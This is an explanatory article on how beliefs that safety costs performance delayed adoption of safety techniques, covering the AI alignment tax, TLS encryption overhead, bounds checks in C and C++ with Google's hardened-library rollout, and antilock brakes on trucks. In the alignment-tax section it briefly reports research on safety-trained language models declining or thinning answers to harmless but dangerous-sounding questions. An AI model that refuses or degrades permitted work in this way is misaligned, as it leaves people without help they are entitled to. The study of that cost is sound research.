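# How beliefs that safety costs performance shaped the adoption of safety techniques

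## What it means for safety to cost performance

A safety technique is anything that engineers add to a product, or to the way they make it, so that it does less harm. An antilock braking system (ABS) senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases its brake. A bounds check tests whether an array access in a running program falls inside the array. Developers of language models train them on human feedback, partly so that the models decline dangerous requests. Each of these techniques can also make the product perform worse. The bounds check may slow the program, and the training may make the model decline harmless questions. A technique's performance cost is the loss in speed, capability or usefulness that it causes. Engineers have often left a technique out because they expected that loss to be large.

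AI researchers call the performance lost by making a model behave as intended the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. The earliest use in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* is from a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the entry on the forum LessWrong, the tax ranges from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum, where an aligned system is useless and the only choice is between an unaligned one and none. Real cases should fall in between, where Christiano sees the options as being willing to accept the tax or doing research to reduce it.

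### Believed, measured and attainable cost

People who argue about the cost of a safety technique often mean different quantities. The believed cost is the performance practitioners expect to lose. The measured cost is the loss that tests at the time show. The attainable cost is the loss that remains after serious engineering to reduce it.

Web encryption shows how far the believed performance cost of a safety technique can differ from the actual cost. The protocol behind "https" addresses, called SSL and later TLS, encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read it. This requires extra computation on the server, mostly during a "handshake" when a visitor first connects. In 2008, many people believed this would be a heavy burden, but others disagreed. That July, on a mailing list for network operators, Steven Bellovin recalled a competent system designer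 who wanted https but expected it to multiply the total system cost by ten. Sam (2008) replied that dedicated hardware in front of the web servers handled the encryption. A week later, Matthew Petach predicted on the same list that Gmail would find full-time encryption "challenging and painful" once it had as many users as Yahoo. Patrick (2008) answered that some processors already had encryption circuits on board.

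Measurements supported the belief that encryption slowed web servers. Around 2002, Coarfa, Druschel and Wallach, in *Performance Analysis of TLS Web Servers*, replayed realistic traffic against the same server with and without encryption. Encryption cut the number of pages the server could deliver by a factor of 3.4 to 9. They then replaced each piece of the encryption in turn with a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing, and measured again. The gain from removing a piece is the most that anyone could gain by making it faster. Before anyone has done the engineering, a test can hardly get closer to the smallest achievable slowdown.

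In January 2010 Google switched every Gmail user to https by default. According to ImperialViolet's *Overclocking SSL* (2010), a Google engineer's write-up of a conference talk, the switch required no extra machines or special hardware, and encryption took less than 1% of the processor load on Google's front-end servers. Processors had become faster, and engineers had cut the memory per connection from about 50 kilobytes to about 5. *How "expensive" is crypto anyway* later reported that the encryption library used about 1.8% of total processor time on Cloudflare's network.

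Comparing the factor of nine with the one percent overstates how much the overhead of encryption fell. Coarfa and colleagues tested servers that did little except hand out files from memory, with no database behind them, so encryption was bound to be a large share of the work. The overhead also depends on key length. The speeds that ImperialViolet quoted for modern hardware assumed 1,024-bit keys, and F5's *Dispelling the New SSL Myth* puts a server's capacity at about a fifth as much with the 2,048-bit keys that became standard from 2011. F5 sells equipment that handles encryption in place of the server, so it has a commercial interest in the figure, but longer keys do require more computation.

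Beliefs differ from measurements partly because few people base their beliefs on measurements. *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) surveyed 564 people at Microsoft about claims on software quality and asked where their strongest opinions came from. Personal experience ranked first, followed by peers and then managers, while research papers ranked fifth out of six. People on two large projects held opposite views on whether geographically scattered teams write worse code, but the records of both projects showed hardly any effect. These beliefs were about defects, not speed, but there is no obvious reason why beliefs about speed should be better founded.

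People also keep beliefs after the conditions that produced them have changed. In November 2013 Michael Still repeated on the operators' list that encrypting web search took "certainly hundreds" of processors. Niels (2013) answered "False" and pasted in Google's figures from 2010. Both could have been right, since several hundred processors may be well under 1% of what a company like Google runs, but an absolute number can sound alarming even when the proportion is small.

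The gap between measured and attainable cost exists because nobody can measure an improvement before somebody invents it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' forecasts with the later costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. Unforeseen innovation explains much of the excess, but some rules cost less because they reduced emissions by less than planned. For the cost per unit of reduction, the two main US agencies in the sample overestimated about as often as they underestimated, so it isn't safe to assume that a rule will turn out cheaper than forecast.

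### Leike's three taxes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax by what the developer gives up. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. Leike guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, cost roughly 5–20% as much to develop as the underlying GPT-3. The sequence of training steps took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its code and data.

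Safety techniques outside AI can carry the same three taxes. Electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to stop a vehicle from skidding off its steered path, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, made it compulsory in 2007. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) documents all three taxes. The performance tax was 2.1 pounds of extra weight on the average passenger car, which would make it burn 2.6 more gallons of fuel over its lifetime. The financial tax was $479 per vehicle, made up of $368 for antilock brakes and $111 for the ESC built on top of them. The time tax was the phase-in, in which large manufacturers had from September 2008 to September 2011 to raise the share of their vehicles with ESC from 55% to 100%.

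The comparison is imperfect because a development tax in Leike's sense is mostly a fixed sum that a developer can spread over many customers, whereas a carmaker buys brake parts for every car. Separating this tax from lost performance is still useful, because someone who complains that stability control "costs too much" almost certainly means the $479, not the 2.6 gallons. Researchers also combine the two. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses "safety tax" to cover both lost capability and the complexity of implementing a technique, and says this tax makes developers less likely to adopt the technique.

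### Putting a number on the loss

The basic formula for performance cost is a subtraction:

performance cost = performance before − performance after

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax as a pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus its score on the same tests after safety training. The tax is positive if the model got worse and negative if it got better.

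Alignment can lower a model's score on one test and raise it on another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that increasing the strength of alignment lowered a Qwen2.5 model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.22 to 65.50, a drop of 16.72 points. The same change raised its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 56.37 to 61.05, a gain of 4.68 points. A Llama model given the same treatment lost only 2.27 points on GSM8K. In *QA-LIGN* (2025), a different method of safety training left GSM8K accuracy 4.09% above the baseline. A model's alignment tax therefore depends on the test and the training method.

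The baseline matters just as much. The $479 figure for stability control assumes a car with neither system. The rule added an average of $58 to the cost of each vehicle manufacturers already planned to build for 2011.

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety* that standard benchmarks can miss the cost of a model's safety behaviour, because ordinary harmless tasks rarely trigger it. They gave harmless questions that sound dangerous to four models and to copies of those models with the refusal mechanism removed, then had another model judge which answer was more helpful. They measured the cost as the share of comparisons won by the copy without the refusal mechanism. On two of the three question sets, extra refusals explained little of this cost. The safeguarded models did answer, but often with less practical detail.

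Some definitions assume that safety training always reduces performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that safety training will "inevitably sacrifice", which is hard to reconcile with the negative results above. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, is more careful and recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together and not assume a loss.

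Benchmark points are also hard to convert into money, so Leike proposed converting them into extra computing. Suppose the unaligned model performs at level Z on some task and the aligned model performs at a lower level Z′. If the aligned model needs T% more computing to answer at level Z, the tax is T%.

One way to use the computing is best-of-n sampling, in which the model produces n answers and the developer keeps the best. If the aligned model always needs best-of-2, it produces two answers instead of one, an increase of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, for which the text gives "4*10% = 40%". By the same convention, the increase should be 30%, because out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and 10 need four, making 130 answers instead of 100. Leike's calculation counts all four answers as extra, though the unaligned model would have produced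 one of them anyway. That method would give 200% for best-of-2. The 40% would be right only if, on those 10 tasks, the model tried once, discarded the result and then produced four new answers, for a total of 140 answers per 100 tasks. The text doesn't describe that, so the figure is probably a slip.

If each of the Qwen model's attempts at a problem independently had a 65.5% chance of success, and a perfect checker picked out the right answer, two attempts would succeed 88% of the time. That is above the original 82%, so the tax would be at most 100%. The true tax would be higher because real failures cluster on the hard problems and checkers make mistakes. More attempts can't recover some losses, such as those from a model always refusing a question.

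How much tax a developer can bear depends on what the system is for. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch easily. A much higher tax can be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research. If their work costs 1% as much as developing the next model before the tax, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%.

### Dating a delay and finding its cause

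An adoption delay is the time between a technique becoming workable and becoming the default in an industry. Its length depends on which dates are chosen for the start and end. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) dates stability control in the US to model year 1995. The delay is 16 years if it ends when the legal requirement took full effect, in September 2011. It is 22 years if it ends when every new model line had stability control as standard, which was the case by 2017. It is 39 years if it ends when stability control is available on 95% of registered vehicles, which the institute forecasts for 2034.

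That last figure depends more on how long people keep their cars than on what any engineer believed. Beliefs about cost affect the design of new products, so the share of new products with the feature is a better measure. Even that share can mislead. Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012) warned that a count of model lines gives a rare luxury car the same weight as a best-seller, and luxury cars tend to get safety features first. The starting date can be just as uncertain. Antilock brakes first appeared on the 1971 Chrysler Imperial, but a modern system has been continuously available only since model year 1985, so the starting date depends on whether the early system counts as workable.

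Showing that a belief caused the delay is even harder, because there are usually several obstacles to adoption at once. *The overengineering and non-deployment of SSL/TLS*, a blog essay from around 2010, lists both the processor load of web encryption and the difficulty of obtaining certificates, the digital documents that prove a site's identity. The adoption figures would look the same whichever one put a website owner off. Leike ran into the same problem with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its rivals and was used less. The products also differed in other ways, and Leike called the link "only correlation".

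Official explanations also need careful reading. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), NHTSA gave the "relatively high cost" of stability control as a reason for making it compulsory, but this refers to price, not performance, and Congress had already ordered a rule. Companies facing regulation may also have reason to exaggerate, as Harrington and colleagues note, so they do not always believe what they say. And the belief that a technique is slow can keep it slow, because an engineer who expects it to be ruinously slow will not spend a year making it fast.

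The most convincing evidence is rare. It would be a dated record of people who were free to adopt a technique, gave performance as their reason for refusing, and then adopted it when its measured effect on performance changed and little else did.

### Three views of the history

One view is that practitioners mostly overestimated how much performance they would lose by adopting safety techniques, and so gained nothing by delaying. On this view, their estimates were too high from the start or had gone out of date, and a fair test or a modest amount of engineering would have shown them that the loss was small.

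Another possibility is that waiting was right because early versions slowed the product badly or failed in use. A version with little effect on performance came later because hardware and engineering had improved. Anyone who judges the earlier decision by that later version will mistake sound judgment for prejudice.

The remaining view is that something other than performance held adoption back: price, old code, a shortage of trained people, doubt that the technique did any good, or a lack of customer demand. On this view, a technique that did not reduce speed or capability would have spread no sooner, though engineers may have talked about performance.

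## The view that the cost was mostly mistaken: bounds checks in C and C++

The history of bounds checks is good evidence that practitioners overestimated how much a safety technique would slow their products. A program that writes past the end of an array overwrites whatever is next in memory, and an attacker who can choose what it writes can often take control of the program. A bounds check stops the program before this happens. Most operating systems, browsers and databases are written in C and C++, which leave the check out by default. For decades programmers defended this on grounds of speed.

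Some users rejected that trade very early. In 1963 Elliott Brothers, a small British computer manufacturer, delivered a compiler for the language ALGOL 60. (A compiler translates source code into machine instructions.) Tony Hoare had designed it so that every program checked each array index against both ends of the array every time the index was used. Many years later the company asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch the checks off to make production runs more efficient. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, Hoare (1980) recalled that they unanimously urged the company not to, because they already knew how often index errors occurred in production, where missing one could be disastrous. He noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned this lesson in 1980, and thought that any respectable branch of engineering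 would have outlawed such carelessness long before.

The story shows that people with slow machines and very little memory thought the checks worth having. Hoare gave no figure for the slowdown, so the story doesn't show that it was small. The customers had also used checked programs for years and had seen the errors that the checks caught. A C programmer whose programs had no such checks lacked that experience to weigh against the expected loss of speed.

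C also makes checking harder than ALGOL did. An ALGOL array has declared bounds, which the running program keeps. A C pointer is only a memory address, so a function that receives a pointer to the start of an array has no information about where the array ends. A checked C program must therefore find the bounds before each comparison, which can add a lot of overhead. C++ offers `std::vector`, a standard library array type that keeps track of its own length, so checking an access requires little more than comparing the index with that length. Much of the confusion about how much bounds checks slow programs comes from applying measurements of checked C pointers to C++ vectors.

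### What the early measurements found

The first tools that added bounds checks to existing C programs typically made them run 2 to 10 times slower. *Baggy Bounds Checking* (Akritidis, Costa and colleagues, 2009) attributes the slowdown to the way those tools looked up the bounds. The tools stored the start and size of every object in a search tree, which the program had to search whenever it checked a pointer.

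The baggy method replaces the tree with a table of single bytes. It rounds every block of memory up to a power of two and places it at an address that is a multiple of its size. One small number, e, the base-2 logarithm of the size, is then enough to describe the block. Suppose the program computes a new pointer p′ from an existing pointer p. The new pointer is inside the same block if

(p XOR p′) >> e = 0

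XOR gives 1 at each bit where the two addresses differ, and the shift (>>) drops the lowest e bits. For a 64-byte block at addresses 128 to 191, e is 6. Moving from address 130 to 190 changes only the lowest six bits, so the result is 0 and the program continues. Moving from 130 to 200 changes a higher bit, so the result is 1 and the check fails. The bounds are "baggy" because a 50-byte array also gets a 64-byte block. The check doesn't detect a small overrun, but the overrun lands in padding and can't damage another object.

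Akritidis and colleagues compiled several programs with and without these checks. With the processor fully loaded, the Apache web server handled 8% fewer requests, and a smaller web server handled 3% fewer. The test suite of OpenSSL, an encryption library, took 10% longer. On SPECINT 2000, a standard set of processor-intensive programs, the average slowdown was 60%. The worst slowdown, 127%, came from a program that often creates pointers just outside an array, which forced the checker to run a slow routine.

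An engineer could thus have quoted either 8% or 60% from the same study to support opposite conclusions. Both figures were accurate measurements of the same tool on different workloads. An almost identical version that kept the old search tree had an average slowdown of 900% on SPECINT. Changing how the program stored the bounds had therefore removed more than nine-tenths of the overhead, and anyone who had used the older tools to judge the attainable overhead would have greatly overestimated it.

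*SoftBound* (Nagarakatte, Zhao and colleagues, 2009) records the bounds of every pointer in a separate area of memory, so it catches overruns within a single object, which the baggy method misses. Full checking made 23 benchmark programs 67% slower on average. Checking only writes reduced this to 22% and still stopped every attack in the test suite. Removing obviously redundant checks had already cut the average for full checking from 80% to 67%, and the researchers expected more advanced methods to cut it further.

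Their results also show why people can overestimate how much a check slows a program. Full checking increased the number of instructions by 133%, twice the increase in running time. Modern processors can execute several instructions at once, and many programs leave some of that capacity idle, so checks can use it. In one program, a fluid simulation called lbm, the processor spent so much time waiting for memory that 82% more instructions added only 3% to the running time. Nagarakatte and colleagues warned that checks would slow programs more on the simpler, low-power processors in phones and embedded devices.

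An independent test of a later version of SoftBound gave much worse results. In *Performance of Compiler-Assisted Memory Safety Checking*, Keaton and Seacord (2014) ran five standard programs with it and found that they took, on average, 5.36 times as long as without checks. The lbm simulation, which had slowed by 3% in the first study, took 86% longer. The added bookkeeping did not slow lbm at all, so the checks themselves must have been responsible, and a likely reason is that the code for them was inefficient.

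Keaton and Seacord then reduced the average slowdown to a factor of 4.72 by moving checks out of loops. Also limiting the checks to writes reduced it to 2.58. Even with no checks, the bookkeeping alone made the programs take 2.07 times as long, so better checks could not have brought this version of SoftBound below that level. Keaton and Seacord judged it too slow for performance-sensitive production software, which was a reasonable conclusion about C with bounds added to every pointer.

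The result for C++ vectors was very different. In *A Case Study of Performance Degradation Attributable to Run-Time Bounds Checks*, Flater and Guthrie (2013), of the US standards agency NIST, observed that programmers leave out safety checks because they assume the checks are slow. They timed 12 versions of a loop that wrote to 10 million array elements in order, using several compiler settings and taking 126,000 timings for each combination. A C++ programmer can write either `v[i]`, which normally has no check, or `v.at(i)`, which always has one. The fastest checked version, which used `v.at(i)`, was only 0.881% slower than the fastest unchecked version of any kind.

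That works out at about 0.015 nanoseconds per element, or a twentieth of one processor cycle. No processor can do a comparison that quickly. The checks must have run while the processor was waiting, probably for memory, since the array was far too large for its cache. Flater and Guthrie warned that the negligible difference could become a severalfold slowdown in a program that made better use of the cache. The test therefore showed that bounds checks don't always slow a program down much, but it could not establish how much they slow down a typical program.

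### A belief that discouraged its own correction

By 2012 the computer scientist John Regehr was puzzled that memory-safety tools were so little used. In *Why Isn't C Memory Safe Yet?*, he cited the baggy method's overheads of 8% and 60% and remarked that programmers used such tools for testing but almost never in production. He wondered whether the tools had hidden drawbacks, such as instability, false alarms and worse slowdowns on real work, and suspected that people also exaggerated these drawbacks because they disliked changing their tools. A reader who worked on embedded systems replied that any "double-digit overhead" was out of the question. Another asked why anyone who could accept a 60% slowdown would not simply use Java or C#, which check bounds anyway. If such programmers had already switched, those still using C would tend to be the ones who cared most about speed, though Regehr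 pointed out that a lot of old C code remained only because nobody could afford to rewrite it.

Chandler Carruth, a compiler engineer at Google, later offered an explanation for why the belief lasted so long. Carruth had also thought that bounds checks would cost too much in production C++, and described the change of mind in a blog post in November 2024. The argument is that the belief discouraged the work that would have disproved it:

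1. C++ engineers believed that bounds checks were too slow for production software.
2. They therefore saw little point in writing checks that were fast enough for production.
3. Compiler engineers had little reason to teach compilers to optimise checks that production programs did not contain.
4. Anyone who switched the checks on to measure them was timing poorly written checks that the compiler handled badly.
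5. The slowdown was large, which seemed to confirm the original belief.

The mistake in this loop is to treat the measured slowdown as the smallest one achievable. Careful, honest engineers can make this mistake while relying on correct measurements. Repeating the test more carefully doesn't help, because the test is sound. Somebody has to improve the checks and the compiler before knowing whether the effort will succeed.

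The improvement came partly from developers of newer languages that check bounds by default. Several of these languages, including Rust, share with C++ an open-source collection of compiler components called LLVM, so their developers needed LLVM to handle the checks well. In the talk *Safety at Scale*, Yasuda (2025), another Google engineer, credits these languages with driving improvements that C++ then inherited. Yasuda also credits Apple's efficient implementation of the checks and a growing industry awareness that production software needed them.

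Other engineers' recollections support the part of the story about compilers. One engineer who replied to Carruth recalled that LLVM had long lagged behind GCC and published research in using the possible range of a number to simplify code. Per Vognsen added that ConstraintElim, a newer component of LLVM, had made a fairly big difference in removing bounds checks.

This account comes from participants, and it fits some sources less well than others. The belief did not stop Nagarakatte and colleagues or Akritidis and colleagues, who spent years trying to make checks fast. Yasuda also notes that Microsoft's C++ compiler had long offered similar library checks. The account better explains why the people who controlled mainstream compilers and libraries gave the problem little attention.

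### How a compiler makes checks disappear

A short loop shows what those people could gain. Keaton and Seacord use one that fills the first 100 elements of an array:

```
for (i = 0; i < 100; ++i)
    a[i] = i;
```

A simple checker adds a comparison before every write, so the loop makes 100 comparisons:

```
for (i = 0; i < 100; ++i) {
    if (i >= length) stop();
    a[i] = i;
}
```

The index rises steadily from 0 to 99, so every write is safe if the array has at least 100 elements. The compiler can therefore move the check out of the loop and make it once:

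```
if (length < 100) stop();
for (i = 0; i < 100; ++i)
    a[i] = i;
```

Sometimes even that one check is unnecessary. If the surrounding code creates the array with exactly 100 elements, the compiler can work out that the check will never fail and delete it. The same happens in the common loop that runs while `i < v.size()`, because the loop's condition already guarantees that the index is inside the vector. The compiled program can then be identical to one without checks.

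Moving a check out of a loop is harder if the loop might stop early. Suppose the loop ends as soon as it finds a zero, and the zero is always within the array. Checking the full range before the loop could stop a program that would never have gone outside the array. Akritidis and colleagues dealt with this by producing two copies of the loop, one with checks and one without. The program runs the unchecked copy if the full range fits within the array, and the checked copy if it does not.

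Removing a check saves the time spent on the comparison and can also restore optimisations that the check had blocked. In the test by Flater and Guthrie, the compiler made the unchecked loop write four numbers at a time, while the checked loop wrote one at a time and so needed four times as many iterations.

Some checks have to stay because the compiler cannot determine the index beforehand, as when a program reads it from a file or a message. These checks matter most, since an attacker is most likely to supply a bad index in such cases. Each check often takes little time because processors predict the result of a comparison and continue without waiting, and a check that almost never fails is easy to predict.

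Profile-guided optimisation reduces the remaining slowdown from bounds checks. Developers record which parts of the program run most often on typical work, and the compiler uses that record when it rebuilds the program. It can move the code that handles failed checks away from the busy parts, so that frequently used instructions stay close together in the processor's cache. It can also copy a small, frequently called function into the code that calls it, where the array's length is often known, and so remove more checks.

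### Google's rollout

Google was large enough to test the belief on real software. Its engineers used libc++, LLVM's version of the C++ standard library, which contains `std::vector` and other common data structures. Its "hardened" mode makes `v[i]` check its index, so programmers don't have to rewrite their code to use `v.at(i)`. Because a vector already stores its length, this mode avoids most of the bookkeeping that made SoftBound slow.

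According to Yasuda, the engineers had expected the checks to use too many computing resources in production. They first turned the checks on in late 2022, only in development builds. They then ran them in all tests, then in pre-production systems, where they measured performance, and then in a small group of live services. By 2024 the checks were on by default across Google's server software, including Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps.

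Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) gives the average performance overhead of bounds checks as 0.30%. It had been 0.35% until engineers found and removed one unnecessary check. Profile-guided optimisation helped, but the overhead was small even without it.

The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, some of which were more than a decade old. Google expected the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. Segmentation faults, which are crashes caused by a program accessing memory it isn't allowed to use, became 30% less frequent across the company's production systems. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own security staff acted as attackers.

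Programmers could avoid the checks by opting a whole service out or by using a special unchecked interface at a single point in the code. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Rebert and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at Apple and Google who worked on the hardening, reports that only five services opted out completely, for reasons of reliability or performance. The unchecked interface appeared in just seven places, where the code was correct but the compiler could not prove it.

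Those counts may be better evidence than the average. Yasuda puts the number of production services at Google at around 100,000, so five is a tiny fraction. Teams that run large services have a strong incentive to notice a slowdown, and they could ask for an exemption. If the checks had seriously slowed many of them, more than five should have done so. The count is imperfect, though, because a team might accept a small slowdown to avoid an argument with the security staff.

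One reader objected that the 0.30% could be low because the software was already slow, since a check adds little in percentage terms to a program that wastes most of its time. Carruth replied that a few very busy services account for most of the computing in the figure. Large teams at Google do nothing but remove small inefficiencies from these services. The average therefore mostly reflects highly optimised code, where C++ programmers had most expected checks to hurt performance.

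The rollout comes close to being rare evidence that a belief about performance delayed adoption, but more changed than the measurements. Yasuda lists greater awareness of memory-safety bugs among the reasons for the shift, and without that awareness Google might never have begun the experiment. The belief about speed was an obstacle, but it may not have caused the whole delay by itself.

### From one company to the C++ standard

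In March 2026 the international C++ committee finished the technical work on C++26, a new version of the language that includes a hardened standard library. *C++26 is done!* (Sutter, 2026), a report by a long-standing committee member, says the hardening covers dozens of the most common operations on vectors, strings and similar types. Apple and Google had already deployed this kind of hardening before the committee standardised it, and Sutter used the 0.3% average to argue that the design worked in practice.

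Sutter expected companies to take up C++26 much faster than the previous three versions. Demand for its main features was high, and compiler developers had implemented about two-thirds of them while the committee was still working. Sutter also promised that existing C++ code would become safer "just by recompiling".

Whether this happens depends on the compiler and library settings. C++26 defines what a hardened library must check, but suppliers can still provide an unhardened one. LLVM's *Hardening Modes*, the documentation for libc++, lists the default as "none", which means no checks. Companies that distribute the library can choose a different default, and programmers can switch the checks on with one compiler option. For most projects, LLVM recommends "fast", the hardened mode with the fewest checks. In late 2026 the hardened library was part of the standard and in use at very large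 companies, but it was not yet the default everywhere.

The choice of default affects how widely bounds checks are used. C++ programmers have been able to write `v.at(i)` for checked access since the first C++ standard in 1998, but Flater and Guthrie observed that the usual style was still the unchecked `v[i]`. A technique that programmers must remember to use on each line can remain rare even when it hardly slows the program. Google's rollout made checking the default, so programmers had to ask for the unchecked version.

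### How much the 0.3% proves

An average can hide large local slowdowns. The effect on the total is the slowdown in the affected work multiplied by that work's share of all computing:

overall slowdown = share of work × slowdown in that work

An average slowdown of 0.3% could come from 5% of the work becoming 6% slower, or from 1% becoming 30% slower, with the rest unchanged. In the second case, the old belief would have been correct for the people responsible for that 1%. The C++ site wrocpp, citing a paper submitted to the standards committee, reports that few workloads at Google lost more than 2%, which suggests that such large slowdowns were rare. Leaving the seven places unchecked also removed some of the worst cases before anyone calculated the average.

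Small percentages can still be expensive for a large company. If a company had a million servers, a 0.3% overhead would take up the work of 3,000 of them. Google described the extra computing it needed as a "substantial commitment". The company also spent about two years on the rollout, fixing bugs and watching for crashes. In Leike's terms, the performance tax was very low, but the development tax and the time to deployment were not. Yasuda recalls having to persuade teams about crashes as well as speed. An out-of-bounds read that used to go unnoticed may now stop a service every time it happens. This is safer, but it can make the service look less reliable to the people running it.

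More seriously, the hardened library protects only part of a program. It checks operations on its own data structures but not on ordinary C pointers, of which Yasuda counts around 10 million at Google. Even in the standard types, checking iterators (objects that step through a collection) may require the library to store them differently, which can make new code incompatible with old. LLVM's *Hardening in libc++*, the proposal for these modes, also set strict criteria for including checks in the production mode, to keep it fast.

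SoftBound's 67% overhead and the hardened library's 0.3% are for different amounts of protection, so they don't show how far the overhead of bounds checks has fallen. SoftBound tried to protect every pointer in existing C code, while the hardened library protects the cases where the bounds are already available. Some of the difference comes from better compilers, but much of it comes from choosing an easier problem. Google's next step is to move more code to types that carry their own bounds, but the overhead of full coverage can't be inferred from the 0.3%.

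The belief may have been wrong all along, or it may have become wrong only later. Flater and Guthrie measured a slowdown of just 0.881%, so at least some C++ loops could have been checked by 2013 with little effect on speed. But compilers have improved since then, including at removing bounds checks. A direct test would be to compile the modern hardened library with a compiler from around 2010 and run the same programs. A small slowdown would mean that engineers had been mistaken for many years, while a large one would mean that they had been right at first and slow to notice the change, or right only because nobody had bothered to improve the compiler.

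The evidence for bounds checks also doesn't extend to all of memory safety. Bounds checks provide spatial safety but not temporal safety, which prevents a program from using memory after freeing it. A pointer can have correct bounds and still refer to an object that no longer exists. To catch this at run time, the system must track whether each object is still alive, for example by counting the references to it or delaying the reuse of its memory. Yasuda says that the overhead of these methods has fallen a lot but is still several times that of bounds checks, and Carruth also continued to regard the overhead of temporal safety in C++ as high.

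Google therefore looked for temporal errors before the program runs. Its engineers added notes to important library functions about which objects must outlive others, and improved the compiler's warnings about violations. These warnings do not slow the finished program, but Yasuda estimates that they would have prevented only about 17% of the use-after-free errors that Google detected in production.

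## The view that the cost was real and waiting was right: antilock brakes on heavy trucks

Programmers overestimated how much bounds checks would slow their software, but the American regulator NHTSA underestimated the problems with antilock brakes on heavy trucks. In the 1970s it believed that the devices were reliable and in effect made them compulsory. Many soon stopped working, some operators disconnected them, and in 1978 a federal court struck the requirement down. Manufacturers did not have to fit antilock brakes to new truck tractors, the front units that pull trailers, again until 1997.

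Antilock brakes could make braking itself worse. A truck whose antilock brakes malfunctioned could be harder to control than an older truck without them, so an operator who preferred the old brakes was not simply trading safety for money.

### How an antilock brake works

A tyre has a limited amount of grip, which it needs both to slow the vehicle and to keep it pointing the right way. How much is available for each depends on wheel slip, the percentage by which a braked wheel turns more slowly than a freely rolling one:

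wheel slip = (free-rolling speed − actual speed) / free-rolling speed × 100%

A locked wheel has 100% slip. Braking force is greatest at about 10–20% slip, according to the technical appendix to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the rule that eventually brought antilock brakes back. Beyond that point, braking force falls slightly on dry roads and much more on wet ones. The sideways force that stops the vehicle from spinning falls much further.

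The appendix gives the example of a vehicle braking in a bend. Before braking, the sideways force available is 0.55 times the load on the front tyres and 0.45 times the load on the rear. The driver then brakes so hard that the front wheels reach 20% slip and the rear wheels lock. The front figure drops to 0.25 and the rear to 0.03. The front tyres now have eight times as much sideways grip as the rear tyres, so the back of the vehicle swings round.

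On a tractor with a trailer, the outcome depends on which wheels lock:

- If the steering wheels lock, the truck goes straight on and the driver can't steer, but the driver usually notices at once and can ease off the brakes.
- If the trailer's wheels lock, the trailer swings outwards, often slowly enough for the driver to bring it back.
- If the tractor's rear wheels lock, the tractor starts to spin and the vehicle folds up at the joint. This is a jackknife, and it usually happens too quickly for the driver to stop it.

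Empty trucks are especially at risk because a lightly loaded wheel locks more easily.

An antilock system prevents this by repeatedly adjusting the brakes:

1. The driver presses the pedal, and compressed air applies the brakes.
2. A sensor measures how fast the wheel is turning.
3. An electronic controller compares this with its estimate of the vehicle's speed to work out the slip.
4. If the slip is too high, the controller makes a valve release some of the air, and the wheel speeds up.
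5. When the slip has fallen enough, the valve lets the pressure rise again, but never above the level set by the driver's foot.

Preventing wheel lock is harder with a truck's air brakes than with a car's hydraulic brakes. Air takes time to leave the brake, and a heavy wheel takes time to regain speed. In one test on ice, a locked truck wheel took 0.20 to 0.34 seconds to catch up with the vehicle, and each full cycle took more than 0.7 seconds. NHTSA describes a 1970s system that could not release air fast enough in a panic stop to keep some wheels from locking. Most controllers at that time used analogue electronics, which responded more slowly than later digital electronics and could not follow such complex instructions.

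### Standard 121

In 1970 the agency proposed requiring trucks to stop from 60 mph on a dry road within 217 feet, without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. The proposal became Standard 121. It did not explicitly require antilock brakes, but most manufacturers told the agency they could not comply without them.

The agency then relaxed the distance repeatedly. Ely (1978), in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, the court opinion that ended the requirement, records these changes:

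| Year | Distance allowed from 60 mph | Agency's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 217 feet | Original proposal |
| 1971 | 245 feet | To reflect the grip of the test surface more accurately |
| 1974 | 258 feet | To allow for variation in production |
| 1975 | 277 feet | To let manufacturers fit less powerful front brakes |
| 1976 | 293 feet | To correct poor handling in some of the new trucks |

After several postponements, the rule took effect for trucks in March 1975.

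Variation between trucks made the required stopping distances harder to meet. General Motors reported that the stopping distances of similar trucks could differ by as much as 20% because their brake parts varied. A manufacturer had to be sure every truck would pass, since a failure could mean a recall. If the worst truck needed 20% more road than the best, and the worst had to stop within 245 feet, the best had to stop in about 204 feet. Manufacturers therefore fitted much more powerful front brakes than the limit alone required, along with stronger axles and new brake linings. International Harvester said the standard had forced it to introduce 40,000 new part numbers.

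The agency had reasons for confidence. Some trucks met the limits easily, and cars and aircraft already used antilock devices. In 1974 the agency cited millions of miles of operation with a failure rate similar to that of other truck equipment. But the device manufacturers had supplied this information, and the worst problems appeared only after mass production began.

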